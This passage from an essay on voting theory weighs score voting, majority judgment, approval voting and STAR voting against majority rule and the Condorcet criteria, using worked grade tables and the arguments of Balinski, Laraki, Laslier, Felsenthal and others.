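We can break any rearrangement of a longer list into such swaps, with one invented candidate for each step. Respect for domination then follows from monotonicity. If A's grades dominate B's, we can raise B's grades one at a time until B has the same distribution as A. Each improved version of B ranks above the one before, and the last one ties with A, so A ranks above the original B.

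The doctoral jury at Paris-Dauphine gave students D and E the same distribution of grades, with one Very Good, four Goods and one Passable each. Two judges graded D higher, one graded E higher, and three graded them the same. Majority rule therefore puts D ahead by two to one, but every method that meets the six conditions results in a tie.

### The conflict with Condorcet

It takes only three voters and three candidates to show that no method can satisfy all six conditions and also be Condorcet-consistent:

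| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each candidate has one 3, one 2 and one 1, so by the theorem all three tie. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and the tie does not violate the Condorcet winner criterion. If C withdraws, A becomes the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet-consistent method must elect A alone. But by independence A and B must remain tied.

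With a slight change, A loses outright. Suppose we double all the grades to make room for grades in between, so that A has 6, 2 and 4 from the three voters and B has 4, 6 and 2. Voter 1 then raises B from 4 to 5. Voters 1 and 3 still prefer A, but B's sorted grades are now 6, 5 and 2 against A's 6, 4 and 2. B's grades therefore dominate, and every method that meets the conditions elects B. Since there are only two candidates, A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Condorcet loser, so all these methods fail both criteria.

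The conflict requires a scale with at least three grades. If voters can only approve or not approve, and we read their preferences from the ballots alone, the candidate with more approvals always wins the pairwise majority too. Voters who approve of both candidates, or of neither, don't change the difference in approvals and express no preference between the two.

A defender of Condorcet has to drop one of the six conditions. Majority rule applied to each pair keeps independence but, as de Swart notes, loses transitivity. This makes it little use in an election, because a cycle doesn't identify a winner. It is better to drop independence, for example by electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and otherwise the candidate with the highest average grade. This method uses the grades and is Condorcet-consistent. In the three-candidate cycle it declares a tie, since every average is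 2, and when C withdraws it elects A.

Defenders of the Condorcet winner criterion already had to give up independence when voters rank the candidates. They could reply that every ranking method gives up something, because Arrow's theorem implies that no method that counts only rankings meets all the conditions. Saari, for instance, replaces independence with a weaker condition that lets a method count the number of candidates between A and B on a ballot. That reply isn't available when voters give grades, because score voting and majority judgment meet every condition. This doesn't refute the Condorcet winner criterion, but its defenders have to explain why meeting it is worth giving up independence.

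The proof connects A to B only through M, who was never a candidate. Under majority rule, A also ties with M, with one vote each and one voter indifferent, and M ties with B in the same way. But A beats B by two to one. If only A and B are standing, one can reasonably ask why comparisons with an invented third candidate should override the preference of two voters out of three. Balinski and Laraki would presumably answer that grades measure each candidate separately, and that two candidates who measure the same as a third must measure the same as each other. That answer works only if voters keep their grades fixed when the list of candidates changes. Balinski and Laraki concede that otherwise even a graded method cannot guarantee independence.

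### What grade distributions discard

The premise that a method should use the relevant information on its ballots seems to favour grades, although methods based on grade distributions ignore which voter gave which pair of grades. The constructed ballots for Hollande and Sarkozy have the same grade distributions as the actual ones, so score voting and majority judgment each give the same result for both sets, even though the majority prefers Sarkozy in one and Hollande in the other. Pairwise majority uses each voter's preference between the two candidates but ignores the size of the gap between their grades. The dispute is therefore about which information on the ballot is relevant.

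The loss is smaller than it looks for score voting, because the difference between two candidates' totals equals the sum of the gaps between the grades each voter gives them, however the grades are paired. If we number the French grades from 0 for To Reject to 6 for Outstanding, Hollande averages about half a grade more than Sarkozy in both sets of ballots. The totals don't show whether that difference comes from many voters with small gaps or a few with large ones. Medians don't provide even the sum of the gaps, because a median depends on a candidate's own grades near the middle.

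Boyer-Kassem, writing about groups of experts who assess factual hypotheses, argues in *Beyond Numbers* that it should not matter who gave which grade. In his example, Alice grades hypothesis B Good and A Fair, Bob grades B Fair and A Poor, and Carmen grades A Excellent and B Poor. Both hypotheses receive a Fair and a Poor, and A's remaining grade is Excellent while B's is Good, yet a majority vote selects B. Boyer-Kassem thinks a hypothesis should be judged by its overall assessment. He objects that a majority vote instead makes comparisons twice, first within each expert's judgment and then between the experts, and loses information at the first stage.

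This argument is persuasive for hypotheses but less so for elections. The experts want to know which hypothesis is better supported, and Alice and Bob have no claim that their joint preference should prevail. But if A and B are candidates for mayor, Alice and Bob will have to live under whoever wins, and both prefer B. They might reasonably want that shared preference to count, and the grade distributions leave it out.

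### An equal share of power

The majoritarian reply to the argument builds on this difference. It treats a vote as an equal share of power over a joint decision, not a measure of feeling, so the gaps between a voter's grades are irrelevant. Hyland, in *Majority rule*, sets out the reasoning behind the slogan "one person, one vote; one vote, one weight". Each citizen is entitled to the same power, so each vote has the same value, and the option with more votes has more power behind it. If the minority gets its way, its members must have had more power than the members of the majority.

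The last step does not follow. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, attributes the same claim to Dahl and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and refutes it with a procedure called lottery voting. Everyone votes for an option, and then one ballot drawn at random decides. If 60 people vote for A and 40 for B, each voter has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, and B has a 40% chance of winning. If B wins, the minority prevails even though every vote had equal weight. Saunders uses this example to show that majority rule needs a justification beyond equality, and he does not recommend the lottery for every decision.

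Score voting leaves nothing to chance, so it answers a majoritarian who might dismiss the lottery as a special case. It also treats voters equally in the sense May's theorem requires, because every voter has the same scale and exchanging ballots does not change the result. May's conditions lead to majority rule only because his voters can record nothing except which candidate they prefer. When ballots carry grades, Balinski and Laraki's theorem shows that anonymity and neutrality allow infinitely many methods. Getting majority rule then requires assuming that only each voter's order of the candidates counts, which is the point in dispute.

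The Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for voting reform, proposes a different test of equality. However one person votes, another should be able to cast an equal and opposite vote. Score voting passes, because on a scale from 0 to 10 a ballot that gives x a 1 and y a 10 is offset by one that gives x a 9 and y a 0. Majority rule between two candidates also passes, so the test doesn't favour either method. Majority judgment does less well. De Swart describes a case in which X beats Y among five judges, but adding a sixth who grades both Poor makes Y the winner. The sixth ballot expresses no preference between the two, so it should need nothing to offset it, yet it changes the result.

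In the three-voter example, voter 1 had as much power as voter 3. If she had given x a 10 and y a 1, the totals would have been 19 to 18 and the medians 8 to 7, both in favour of x. She could have made x win but didn't, because she thought the two candidates were nearly equal. The majoritarian can object that this equal power means little, because voter 1 cannot use all of hers while grading sincerely, so voters who feel more strongly have more influence.

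This is the best form of the reply, but it faces two objections. First, the voters who lose influence are, by their own account, those who lose least. If y wins, voter 1 gets a candidate one point worse than the one she wanted. Second, no method can give every voter equal influence on the result. Hyland takes up a distinction from Jack Lively's book *Democracy* (1975) between equality before the vote, when nobody is at an institutional disadvantage, and equality afterwards, when everyone's vote has contributed equally to the outcome. A procedure can guarantee equality before the vote, but not afterwards where people disagree, since votes for the losing side have not helped to bring about the result. Majority rule and score voting both provide only the first kind of equality.

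Hyland considers another defence of majority rule, which looks at many decisions instead of one. A person is more likely to belong to a majority than to a minority, so over a long series of votes everyone should win more often than they lose. A minority that cares strongly about one vote would be compensated in later ones. But he points out that such averages are reliable only over more than a thousand decisions, and a country that elects a president every five years would need five thousand years to make that many. The votes must also be independent of each other. If the electorate consists of Reds and Blues who always vote as blocs, the smaller bloc loses every time.

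Balinski and Laraki ask why grades should be acceptable for judging skaters or wines but not for electing presidents. One answer is that a skating judge has no stake in who wins, whereas citizens are deciding who will govern them. They would reply that a grade reports merit, not the voter's satisfaction with the outcome. In the 2002 French run-off, left-wing voters were delighted to see Jacques Chirac defeat the far-right leader Jean-Marie Le Pen, but most of them would probably have graded Chirac only Fair or Poor. If grades report merit, the complaint that feelings should carry no weight doesn't apply to them. But this also undermines the use of grades to solve Dahl's problem, because a judgment of merit doesn't reveal how much a voter minds losing. Supporters of grades therefore have to decide whether grades report merit or strength of feeling before they can say why the extra information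 is relevant.

A majoritarian can still hold that a ballot should settle only who is preferred to whom, and so reject the premise that gaps between grades are relevant. The theorem about grade distributions gives them no reason to change their mind. But they cannot derive their view from the equality of voters, since methods that count gaps can also treat voters equally.

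## Averages, medians and approvals compared

If the gaps between a voter's grades matter, the voting method needs to respond to them. Averages, medians and approvals treat these gaps differently, so the strength of voters' preferences may justify overriding a majority under one method but not under another.

### Overriding an outright majority

Felsenthal criticizes approval voting, score voting and majority judgment because each can reject a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, and each can elect one whom more than half rank last. He counts both failures among the "cardinal sins" that he thinks should disqualify a method. In his survey, majority judgment is open to ten paradoxes, more than any other method, while approval voting is open to eight and score voting to seven. But score voting and majority judgment are the only two of his 17 methods under which a loser's withdrawal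 never changes the winner.

Most methods can fail in these ways only when at least three candidates stand. Score voting and majority judgment can do so with two, as in Felsenthal's example with grades from 1 to 10:

| Voter | Grade for x | Grade for y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Average of all five | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Four of the five voters prefer x, and three of them give y the lowest possible grade, but y wins under score voting. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each put x ahead by one point and voter 5 puts x ahead by three, for a total of six points, while voter 4 puts y ahead by seven.

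Majority judgment elects x on these ballots, with a median of 2 against 1. In another of Felsenthal's examples, it fails to elect the candidate most voters prefer. If we replace his letter grades with numbers from 1 to 8, voters 1, 2 and 3 give x a 2, a 3 and an 8, and give y a 1, a 6 and a 7. Voters 1 and 3 prefer x, but y wins with a median of 6 against 3.

In both examples the outvoted side has the stronger preference. In the second, two voters prefer x by one point each and the third prefers y by three, so score voting would elect y too. Felsenthal defines his cardinal sins by rankings alone. Someone who thinks intensity matters could accept results like these if a difference in intensity always explained them, as it does under score voting.

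### How small a minority can win under score voting

Suppose more voters prefer x to y than y to x. Voters who grade the two equally add nothing to the difference between the totals, so we can leave them out. If a share p of the remaining voters prefer y, then y has the higher total exactly when

p × (average gap among those who prefer y) > (1 − p) × (average gap among those who prefer x).

Since p is less than one half, the minority's average gap must be larger than the majority's. If the majority is three times the size of the minority, the minority's average gap must be more than three times the majority's. Score voting therefore overrides a majority only when the minority reports a stronger preference on average. This remains true when other candidates stand, because their grades don't affect the totals of x and y.

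On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to K, a voter who prefers x must grade x at least one point higher than y, and a voter who prefers y can grade y at most K points higher than x. If a minority of voters, with share p, prefers y and both groups grade at these limits, y beats x when pK > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(K + 1).

| Scale | A minority can win if it exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% |
| 0 to 2 | 33.3% |
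| 0 to 5 | 16.7% |
| 0 to 10 | 9.1% |
| 0 to 20 | 4.8% |
| 0 to 100 | 1.0% |

On the scale from 0 to 10, ten voters who give y a 10 and x a 0 outweigh 90 voters who put x one point ahead, by 100 points to 90. Nine such voters could not outweigh 91. If the top grade is K and the majority puts x ahead by d points on average, the minority must make up more than d/(K + d) of the voters to outweigh it. With K = 10, that threshold is 16.7% for a gap of two points, a third for a gap of five, and half if the majority also uses the whole scale.

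A finer scale lowers the threshold only because it lets voters record smaller preferences. Voters who put x one point ahead on a scale from 0 to 10 might put x ten points ahead on a scale from 0 to 100, which would leave the threshold at 9.1%.

Supporters of score voting see its ability to override a majority as a merit. In *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, the Center for Range Voting, an American group that campaigns for the method, gives the example of three friends ordering a pizza. Two of them grade pepperoni 9 and mushroom 8. The third can't eat pepperoni for religious reasons and grades it 0 and mushroom 9. The majority prefers pepperoni, which also has the higher median, but mushroom, which all three can eat, wins on points by 25 to 18.

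The same arithmetic can help a less sympathetic minority. If a tenth of a town can't bear anyone dancing on a Sunday, and everyone else only slightly prefers to allow it, the town may ban it under score voting. Whether that is a fault depends on what the preference is about, and the scores don't record that. The minority's small size is a weaker objection than it seems, because a tenth of the voters can win only if the rest report that they hardly care. The objection becomes serious if those reports are unreliable, since a voter who uses the whole scale out of habit has as much effect as one with strong feelings.

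### A hundred voters against one

Majority judgment doesn't add up gaps, and it can override a majority that also has the stronger preferences. Laslier (2018), in *The strange “Majority Judgment”*, gives an example with 101 voters and marks out of 20:

| Voters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A hundred voters grade A nine points above B, and one grades B one point above A. B wins under a median rule, with a median of 10 to A's 9, although A's average is 14.4 and B's is 5.5. If we sort each candidate's grades from high to low, A's are higher in every position except the 51st, which is the median.

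The nine-point gaps have no effect. Laslier explains that a grade counts only as higher or lower than the median. The first 50 voters grade both candidates above the medians and the next 50 grade neither above them, so neither group separates A from B. According to the Center for Range Voting, Rob Lanphier had constructed a very similar example by 1998, years before Balinski and Laraki proposed their method.

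Laslier also retells an example by Warren Smith, who runs the Center's website. It is loosely modelled on the American election of 2000:

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Gore is the Condorcet winner, and 97% of the voters prefer him to Nader, about half of them by 14 points. Nader wins under majority judgment because Gore's supporters give Nader a 6, while Nader's supporters give Gore only a 4.

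Majority judgment can also follow a majority that hardly cares. If the voters form two blocs and everyone in a bloc votes alike, each candidate's median is the grade that the larger bloc gave. The larger bloc then always gets its way, whatever the gaps. Balinski and Laraki present two elections with seven voters that show how little the gaps explain. The table replaces their words with numbers, from 0 for To Reject to 6 for Outstanding, and A is the majority's favourite in both:

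| Election | Candidate | Voters 1 to 4 | Voters 5 to 7 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| First | B | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 4 | 3 |
| Second | A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Second | B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 |

Four voters prefer A by one step in each election. The other three prefer B by three or four steps in the first election and by four steps in the second. Under majority judgment, B wins the first election but loses the second, even though the minority feels more strongly there. Score voting would elect B both times. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that the second election looks like a typical case of the problem Dahl raised, and that majority judgment elects the apathetic majority's candidate in it.

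### The centre of the larger camp

In another of Laslier's examples, voters stand on a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right and give lower grades to candidates who are further away. Voters are spread evenly within each half of the line, with 49% in the left half and 51% in the right. The Condorcet winner is a candidate at the middle voter's position, about 0.51.

Majority judgment instead elects the candidate with the smallest median distance from the voters. Half the voters stand between 0.51 and 1, so a candidate in the middle of that stretch, at about 0.75, has half the electorate within 0.245. The candidate at 0.51 has half the electorate within 0.250, so the candidate at 0.75, in the centre of the right-wing camp, wins by a tiny margin.

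Majority judgment elects the candidate at 0.75, although the candidate at 0.51 is closer to 62.5% of the voters. That candidate also does better when intensity is counted, with an average distance from voters of 0.25 against 0.31. Laslier concludes that majority judgment elects whoever suits the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy, without regard to the other half.

Real ballots have only a few grades, which can hide such a small difference. If we convert the distances into seven equal steps, both candidates have the same median grade, and majority judgment's tie-breaking rule elects the one at 0.51. With five steps, it elects the one at 0.75. The outcome can therefore depend on the number of grades even when the voters and candidates don't move.

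### Balinski's reply

Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, answers that anyone can invent examples that make a voting method look bad, and that Laslier's never occur in practice. In the example with 101 voters, the grades on either side of the median are so far apart that the last voter alone could give A any median from 9 to 20 and B any median from 0 to 11. Balinski also finds it inconceivable that Nader would beat Bush head to head, as he does in Smith's example. He adds that approval voting does no better with the 101 voters, since B wins by 51 approvals to 50 if they approve of every candidate they graded 10 or higher.

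One voter can hardly move the median in a large electorate whose grades are well spread, so extreme cases are unlikely. Majority judgment is still insensitive to large gaps.

Balinski has a better answer to the charge that the median neglects half the voters. The median is the lowest grade left after we set aside the bottom half, but it is also the highest grade left after we set aside the top half, so by Laslier's reasoning the method would neglect everybody. Any voter can shift the median by moving a grade across it, so all have the same power. But they cannot make a large gap count for more than a small one on the same side of the median.

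Balinski dismisses the left-right line as a simplistic model, but he also sees an advantage in the result. If voters are spread evenly along the whole line, every candidate between 0.25 and 0.75 has the same median distance from them, so candidates needn't crowd together at the centre to have a chance, which could give voters more variety. But because these medians are equal, moving one percentage point of the electorate from left to right can shift the winner from the centre to 0.75.

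The two men disagree most about voters who see no difference between the options. Laslier describes nine friends who choose between restaurants by majority judgment. Restaurant A has a median of Quite Good and B a median of Acceptable, so they pick A. Then two more friends arrive. If they rate both restaurants Excellent, B's median jumps to Good while A's stays at Quite Good, and the choice switches to B. It switches to B even if they rate A Excellent and B only Very Good. If they rate both Acceptable, the choice remains A.

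Laslier thinks people who are indifferent between two options, A and B, should not affect the choice between them. Balinski asks why someone who finds both options Excellent should count the same as someone who finds both Insufficient. His question makes sense if the purpose is to measure merit, but these voters have nothing to contribute if it is to weigh how much people care about getting A instead of B.

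Balinski nevertheless maintains that intensity counts under majority judgment. His evidence is the constructed pairing of French grades described earlier, in which Hollande wins although a majority mildly prefers Sarkozy. But Hollande would win with any pairing of the same grades, even one in which nobody prefers Sarkozy and nobody prefers Hollande by more than two steps.

### Polarised pairs

Balinski and Laraki's strongest defence of majority judgment depends on its rule for ties, which matters because short scales often produce equal medians. In a large electorate, the rule compares the shares of voters who graded each of the two candidates above the shared median and the shares who graded each below it. The candidate with the largest of these four shares wins the tie if that share is above the median and loses if it is below.

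In the 2012 poll, Hollande and the centrist Bayrou both had a median of Good. Hollande had 45.05% of his grades above Good and 43.28% below it, while Bayrou had 34.06% above and 40.71% below. Hollande ranks ahead because the largest of these four shares is his 45.05% above Good.

In a small electorate, the rule compares the candidates' middle grades first and moves outwards until they differ. The doctoral jury at Paris-Dauphine gave students B and C the same two middle grades, both Very Good. The next pair outwards was Very Good and Very Good for B, and Excellent and Good for C. When neither pair is better throughout, the rule favours the pair that is closer together, so B ranks ahead. Three judges preferred C and two preferred B, but the three preferred C by only one grade each, while one of the two preferred B by three grades and the other by one. On these real ballots, the strength of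 the judges' preferences fits the rule's decision to rank B ahead despite the majority for C.

The defence is a theorem about polarised pairs, in which the higher a voter grades one candidate, the lower that voter grades the other. Balinski and Laraki argue that majority rule is acceptable for such a pair because no compromise is possible and the choice resembles a jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty. They also think voters are most tempted to exaggerate when a pair is polarised. Infinitely many graded methods meet the six conditions described earlier, but Balinski and Laraki prove that only majority judgment also agrees with majority rule on every polarised pair, ties aside, provided the scale has enough grades for voters to express all their preferences.

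The proof has three steps:

1. Under the six conditions, only the grade distributions matter. We can therefore reassign the grades among the voters without changing the result. Pair A's highest grades with B's lowest, and continue until A's lowest grades go with B's highest. The pair is now polarised.
2. The method has to follow the majority on the reassigned ballots. This fixes the result for every two grade distributions, so at most one method can qualify.
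3. Majority judgment qualifies. Line up the voters from A's highest grade to A's lowest. Along the line A's grades never rise and B's never fall, so A's lead can turn into B's only once. If more than half the voters come before that point, A has the higher median. If neither candidate has more than half, the voters in the middle give both the same grade, and the rule for ties favours the candidate with more supporters.

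Majority judgment therefore treats any ballots as if they were polarised. If we reassign the grades of Laslier's 101 voters in this way, 50 give A a 20 and B a 0, another 50 give A a 9 and B an 11, and one gives A a 9 and B a 10. B then has a majority of 51 to 50. Majority judgment elects B on the original ballots because it gives the same result for both sets of ballots.

Balinski and Laraki use two candidates from the 2012 poll, Marine Le Pen on the far right and Philippe Poutou on the far left, to show that point totals need not agree with majority rule in this way. On the reassigned ballots, 47.63% of voters prefer Poutou and 46.14% prefer Le Pen. But with 6 points for Outstanding, 5 for Excellent and so on down to 0, Le Pen gets 172.75 points per 100 voters and Poutou gets 101.80.

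They count this against score voting, but the poll's actual pairs of grades, which they also print, create a difficulty for majority judgment:

| | Reassigned ballots | Actual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Le Pen graded higher | 46.1% | 42.5% |
| Poutou graded higher | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Same grade | 6.2% | 27.3% |
| Average lead among those who prefer Le Pen | 3.6 steps | 3.0 steps |
| Average lead among those who prefer Poutou | 2.0 steps | 1.9 steps |

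On the actual ballots, more voters prefer Le Pen to Poutou than the reverse, and their preference is stronger. Majority judgment still ranks Poutou seventh and Le Pen eighth. Both have a median of Poor, so the tie is broken by the largest of the four shares of voters who graded either candidate above or below that median. This is the 47.63% who rejected Le Pen, slightly above the 45.73% who rejected Poutou. Both candidates were far from winning, so their order had no practical importance. But the ballots come from a real poll, which weakens Balinski's reply that majority judgment goes against both the number of voters and the strength of their preferences only in invented examples.

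Even on the reassigned ballots, Le Pen's smaller group has much stronger preferences than the larger group, as in Dahl's problem. Majority judgment's agreement with majority rule on polarised pairs is therefore a reason to prefer it only if one thinks the majority should win in such a case. Someone who wants grades to protect intense minorities has reason to prefer score voting. The best argument for majority judgment's departures from majority rule is that they reflect the electorate's opinion of each candidate's merit.

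### Approval and the preferences it hides

An approval ballot doesn't record how much a voter prefers one option to another, so strength of preference can affect the result only through where each voter draws the line for approval. A strong preference can sometimes decide the result this way. If the three friends approve of every pizza they graded 5 or higher, mushroom beats pepperoni by three approvals to two, because the two who slightly prefer pepperoni approve of both and the third, who strongly objects to pepperoni, doesn't approve of it.

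As noted earlier, the approval winner always has a pairwise majority if we read preferences from the approvals alone. On those ballots mushroom beats pepperoni by one to nothing, with two voters showing no preference, although two of the three friends would rather have pepperoni. An electorate of 15 voters from Felsenthal shows how much approvals can hide:

| Voters | Ranking | Approve of |
|---|---|---|
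| 6 | a, b, c | a |
| 4 | b, c, a | b |
| 1 | c, a, b | c and a |
| 4 | c, b, a | c |

Candidate a wins with seven approvals, against five for c and four for b. Judged by approvals, a also beats b by seven to four and c by six to four, but in the full rankings a loses to b by eight to seven and to c by nine to six. Eight of the 15 voters rank a last, so a is an absolute loser as well as the Condorcet loser.

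This result may have nothing to do with how strongly voters feel. The eight voters who rank a last might see little difference between a and their second choice, or they might detest a and have approved only one candidate for some other reason. If all eight had approved both b and c, c would have won with nine approvals to b's eight and a's seven.

Felsenthal's other examples are not equally convincing. In one, 51 of 100 voters rank a first, but all the voters approve of their top two candidates and b wins with 100 approvals. He counts this as a serious failure, though many people would welcome a candidate whom everyone approves of. In another, three voters each approve of three out of four candidates. All three voters prefer a to b, but a and b get three approvals each, so a random tie-break could elect b. Electing b over a against everyone's preference is harder to defend, and a scale with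 more grades would have let the voters prevent it.

### The paradox of grading systems

Brams and Potthoff say that a paradox of grading systems occurs when averages and pairwise majorities select different winners. They compare the set of candidates with the highest average grade to the set of pairwise winners, which contains the Condorcet winner according to the grades or, if there is none, every candidate in the leading cycle. The paradox is strong if the two sets have no candidate in common, and weak if they overlap but differ.

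In an extreme case, five voters grade A, B and C from 0 to 5. One voter gives A a 5 and both B and C a 0. The other four give A a 0 and both B and C a 1. A has the highest average, 1 against 0.8, although four of the five voters prefer both rivals to A. A's one supporter is 20% of the voters, more than the 16.7% that the bound for score voting requires.

Brams and Potthoff also construct a case in which averages, medians and pairwise majorities each select a different winner:

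| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 1 |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by three to two and B by four to two, with the other voters indifferent. Intensity explains why score voting elects A instead, since the two voters who prefer A to C do so by two steps and the three who prefer C do so by one. But intensity can't explain why majority judgment elects B, the Condorcet loser, over A, because four voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, all by one step.

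Every voter here gives two candidates the same grade and the third a lower one. If they all approve of their two favourites, C wins with seven approvals to A's six and B's five. With only two grades the paradox can't occur, and Brams and Potthoff prove that medians and the Borda count also select the same winner. Instant runoff may still select someone else.

Brams and Potthoff see a trade-off between letting voters say more with a longer scale and preventing the paradox with only two grades. They choose approval voting, partly because voters with a longer scale have an incentive to use mainly its ends, and partly because approval voting makes each voter decide which middling candidates deserve support. In the 1912 American presidential election, Woodrow Wilson won with 41% of the vote, against 27% for Theodore Roosevelt and 24% for William Howard Taft. Brams and Potthoff suggest that Roosevelt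 would have won with 51% if Taft's supporters had approved of him as well.

The trade-off favours approval voting less than they suggest. Having only two grades prevents the paradox because voters can't record the preferences that would reveal it. In Felsenthal's example with 15 voters, a wins every contest on the approvals, so there is no paradox of grading systems, yet more than half of the voters rank a last. A longer scale would at least have let them record that ranking.

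### Adding a runoff

A method can also use grades to choose two finalists and let the majority choose between them. In one version, called STAR voting (score then automatic runoff), the two candidates with the highest totals become the finalists. Each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist it grades higher.

Like plurality with a runoff, this method can't elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to beat the other finalist. A tie for second place in the totals needs a tie-break but doesn't change this. The guarantee depends on the ballots recording the voters' preferences. Someone who prefers one finalist but gave both the same grade doesn't affect the runoff, unless the voters return for a second round.

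In the five-voter electorate from the beginning, score voting elected A, the Condorcet loser. With a runoff, A and C advance, and C, the Condorcet winner, wins three to two. But a Condorcet winner can also miss the runoff. In the third version of the stretched grades, the averages were 3.6 for A, 5.2 for B and 6.2 for C, so B and C advance, and B wins four to one. The runoff prevents the election of C, the Condorcet loser, but A, the Condorcet winner, has already been eliminated.

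With only two candidates, both reach the runoff and the grades make no difference, so the three friends would order pepperoni by two votes to one. Suppose the menu also offers mushroom with olives, which they grade 7, 7 and 8. Mushroom has 25 points, mushroom with olives 22 and pepperoni 18, so pepperoni misses the runoff and plain mushroom wins by three votes to none. Adding an option that nobody puts first changes the winner from pepperoni to mushroom, which can't happen under score voting alone if voters keep their other grades the same.

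## Whether a grade means the same from every voter

Score voting picks mushroom over pepperoni for the three friends by adding up the gaps between each friend's grades. That makes sense only if a point is worth about the same to all three. The three-voter election that Rolland and colleagues describe depends on the same assumption, because voter 3, who gives x a 1 and y a 10, may simply grade everything in extremes.

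To remove the effect of such habits, we could stretch each voter's grades until the favourite has a 10 and the other candidate a 0:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, original grades | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| y, original grades | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7.3 | 7 |
| x, stretched grades | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 10 |
| y, stretched grades | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |

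Now x, the Condorcet winner, wins both by total grade and by majority. With two candidates, stretching always turns score voting into majority rule. Voters who grade the two equally add nothing to the difference between the totals, so if *a* voters prefer x and *b* voters prefer y, x's total exceeds y's by 10(*a* − *b*), which is positive exactly when more voters prefer x.

Balinski and Laraki prove that the same is true of majority judgment and every other method that meets their six conditions. In their proof, *a* voters prefer x, *b* voters prefer y, and each of them exaggerates by giving their preferred candidate a ten and the other a zero. x then has *a* tens and *b* zeros, y has *b* tens and *a* zeros, and the indifferent voters give both candidates the same grades. If *a* is larger than *b*, x's grades dominate y's, and x must win. With two candidates, the case for overriding a majority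 therefore depends on grades having a meaning that voters share.

With more candidates, stretching can still leave the Condorcet winner behind:

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three voters already use the whole scale. A beats each rival by two voters to one, but B wins on points by 28 to 20. If C withdraws and we stretch the grades again, A beats B by 20 to 10. So with stretching, a losing candidate's withdrawal can change the winner, which doesn't happen under ordinary score voting if voters keep their grades fixed.

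Stretching can also change the result a lot. In the five-voter electorate from the beginning, score voting elected A, the Condorcet loser. After stretching, C, the Condorcet winner, wins with 27.2 points, while B has 26.7 and A has 20.

Balinski and Laraki object that this procedure "erases all absolute evaluations". It gives the top grade to every voter's favourite, whether the voter admires that candidate or merely dislikes the others more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about treating everyone's best outcome as equally good. One person may be content with cheap food and another only with caviar, and it isn't obviously fair to count the first person's cheap meal as equal to the second's caviar. But leaving the grades unstretched means assuming that voters who report larger gaps really have stronger preferences.

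### Why numbers alone don't escape Arrow's theorem

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when voters report numbers, if we can't compare one voter's numbers with another's.

Numbers of this kind resemble temperatures on private thermometers, each with its own zero and its own size of degree. We can multiply all of one voter's grades by any positive number and add any other number without losing information, and we can choose different numbers for each voter. A method that respects this must give the same result before and after the change. The rest of the argument is short:

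1. By independence, the order of x and y can depend only on the grades for x and y.
2. We can turn any voter's two grades into any other two in the same order. For example, dividing voter 3's grades by 9 and adding 44/9 turns her 1 and 10 into 5 and 6.
3. The method must treat both versions alike, so it can use only the fact that she prefers y. Since this is true of every voter and every pair, the method uses nothing but rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

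With three candidates, some information about the gaps between grades remains. The first two voters in the last table put B one point below A and nine above C, and that one-to-nine ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose. But under independence, we can't use C's grade to decide between A and B. Stretched score voting uses it, which is why C's withdrawal could change the winner.

If grades have a shared meaning, Arrow's conditions are easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* shows this for ranking candidates by their median grades. No voter is a dictator under this method, because if one voter grades A Good and B Poor and all the others do the reverse, B ranks above A. Arrow accepted late in life that graded ballots fall outside his theorem. In a 2012 interview he described voters who sort the candidates into classes from very good to bad, and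 said that this "changes the nature of voting".

*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) applies the same approach outside elections, to scientists who compare theories by several criteria. They might grade Copernicus's theory "very good" for simplicity and Ptolemy's only "fair", instead of ranking one above the other. The grades must then mean the same across criteria, so that a "very good" for simplicity is comparable with a "very good" for fit with the data.

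### What the median and the average each require

Medians can be compared only if voters' grades match in level, and averages only if the gaps between grades match. A grading habit that distorts one may therefore leave the other unaffected. Suppose voter 2 in the three-voter election is more generous than voter 1, so that voter 2's 8 and 7 mean the same as voter 1's 6 and 5. After correcting for this, x's grades are 6, 6 and 1 and y's are 5, 5 and 10. The median now favours x by 6 to 5, but y still has the higher average, 6.7 to 4.3.

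The average can pick the wrong candidate when a point stands for a larger difference on one voter's scale than on another's. In the original grades, voter 3 puts y nine points ahead, and the other two together put x two points ahead. For x to be the right winner, voter 3 would have to use more than four and a half points for a difference that the others give one point. The average can therefore pick the right candidate even when the scales don't match exactly, though how unequal they can be depends on the election.

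### A common language of grades

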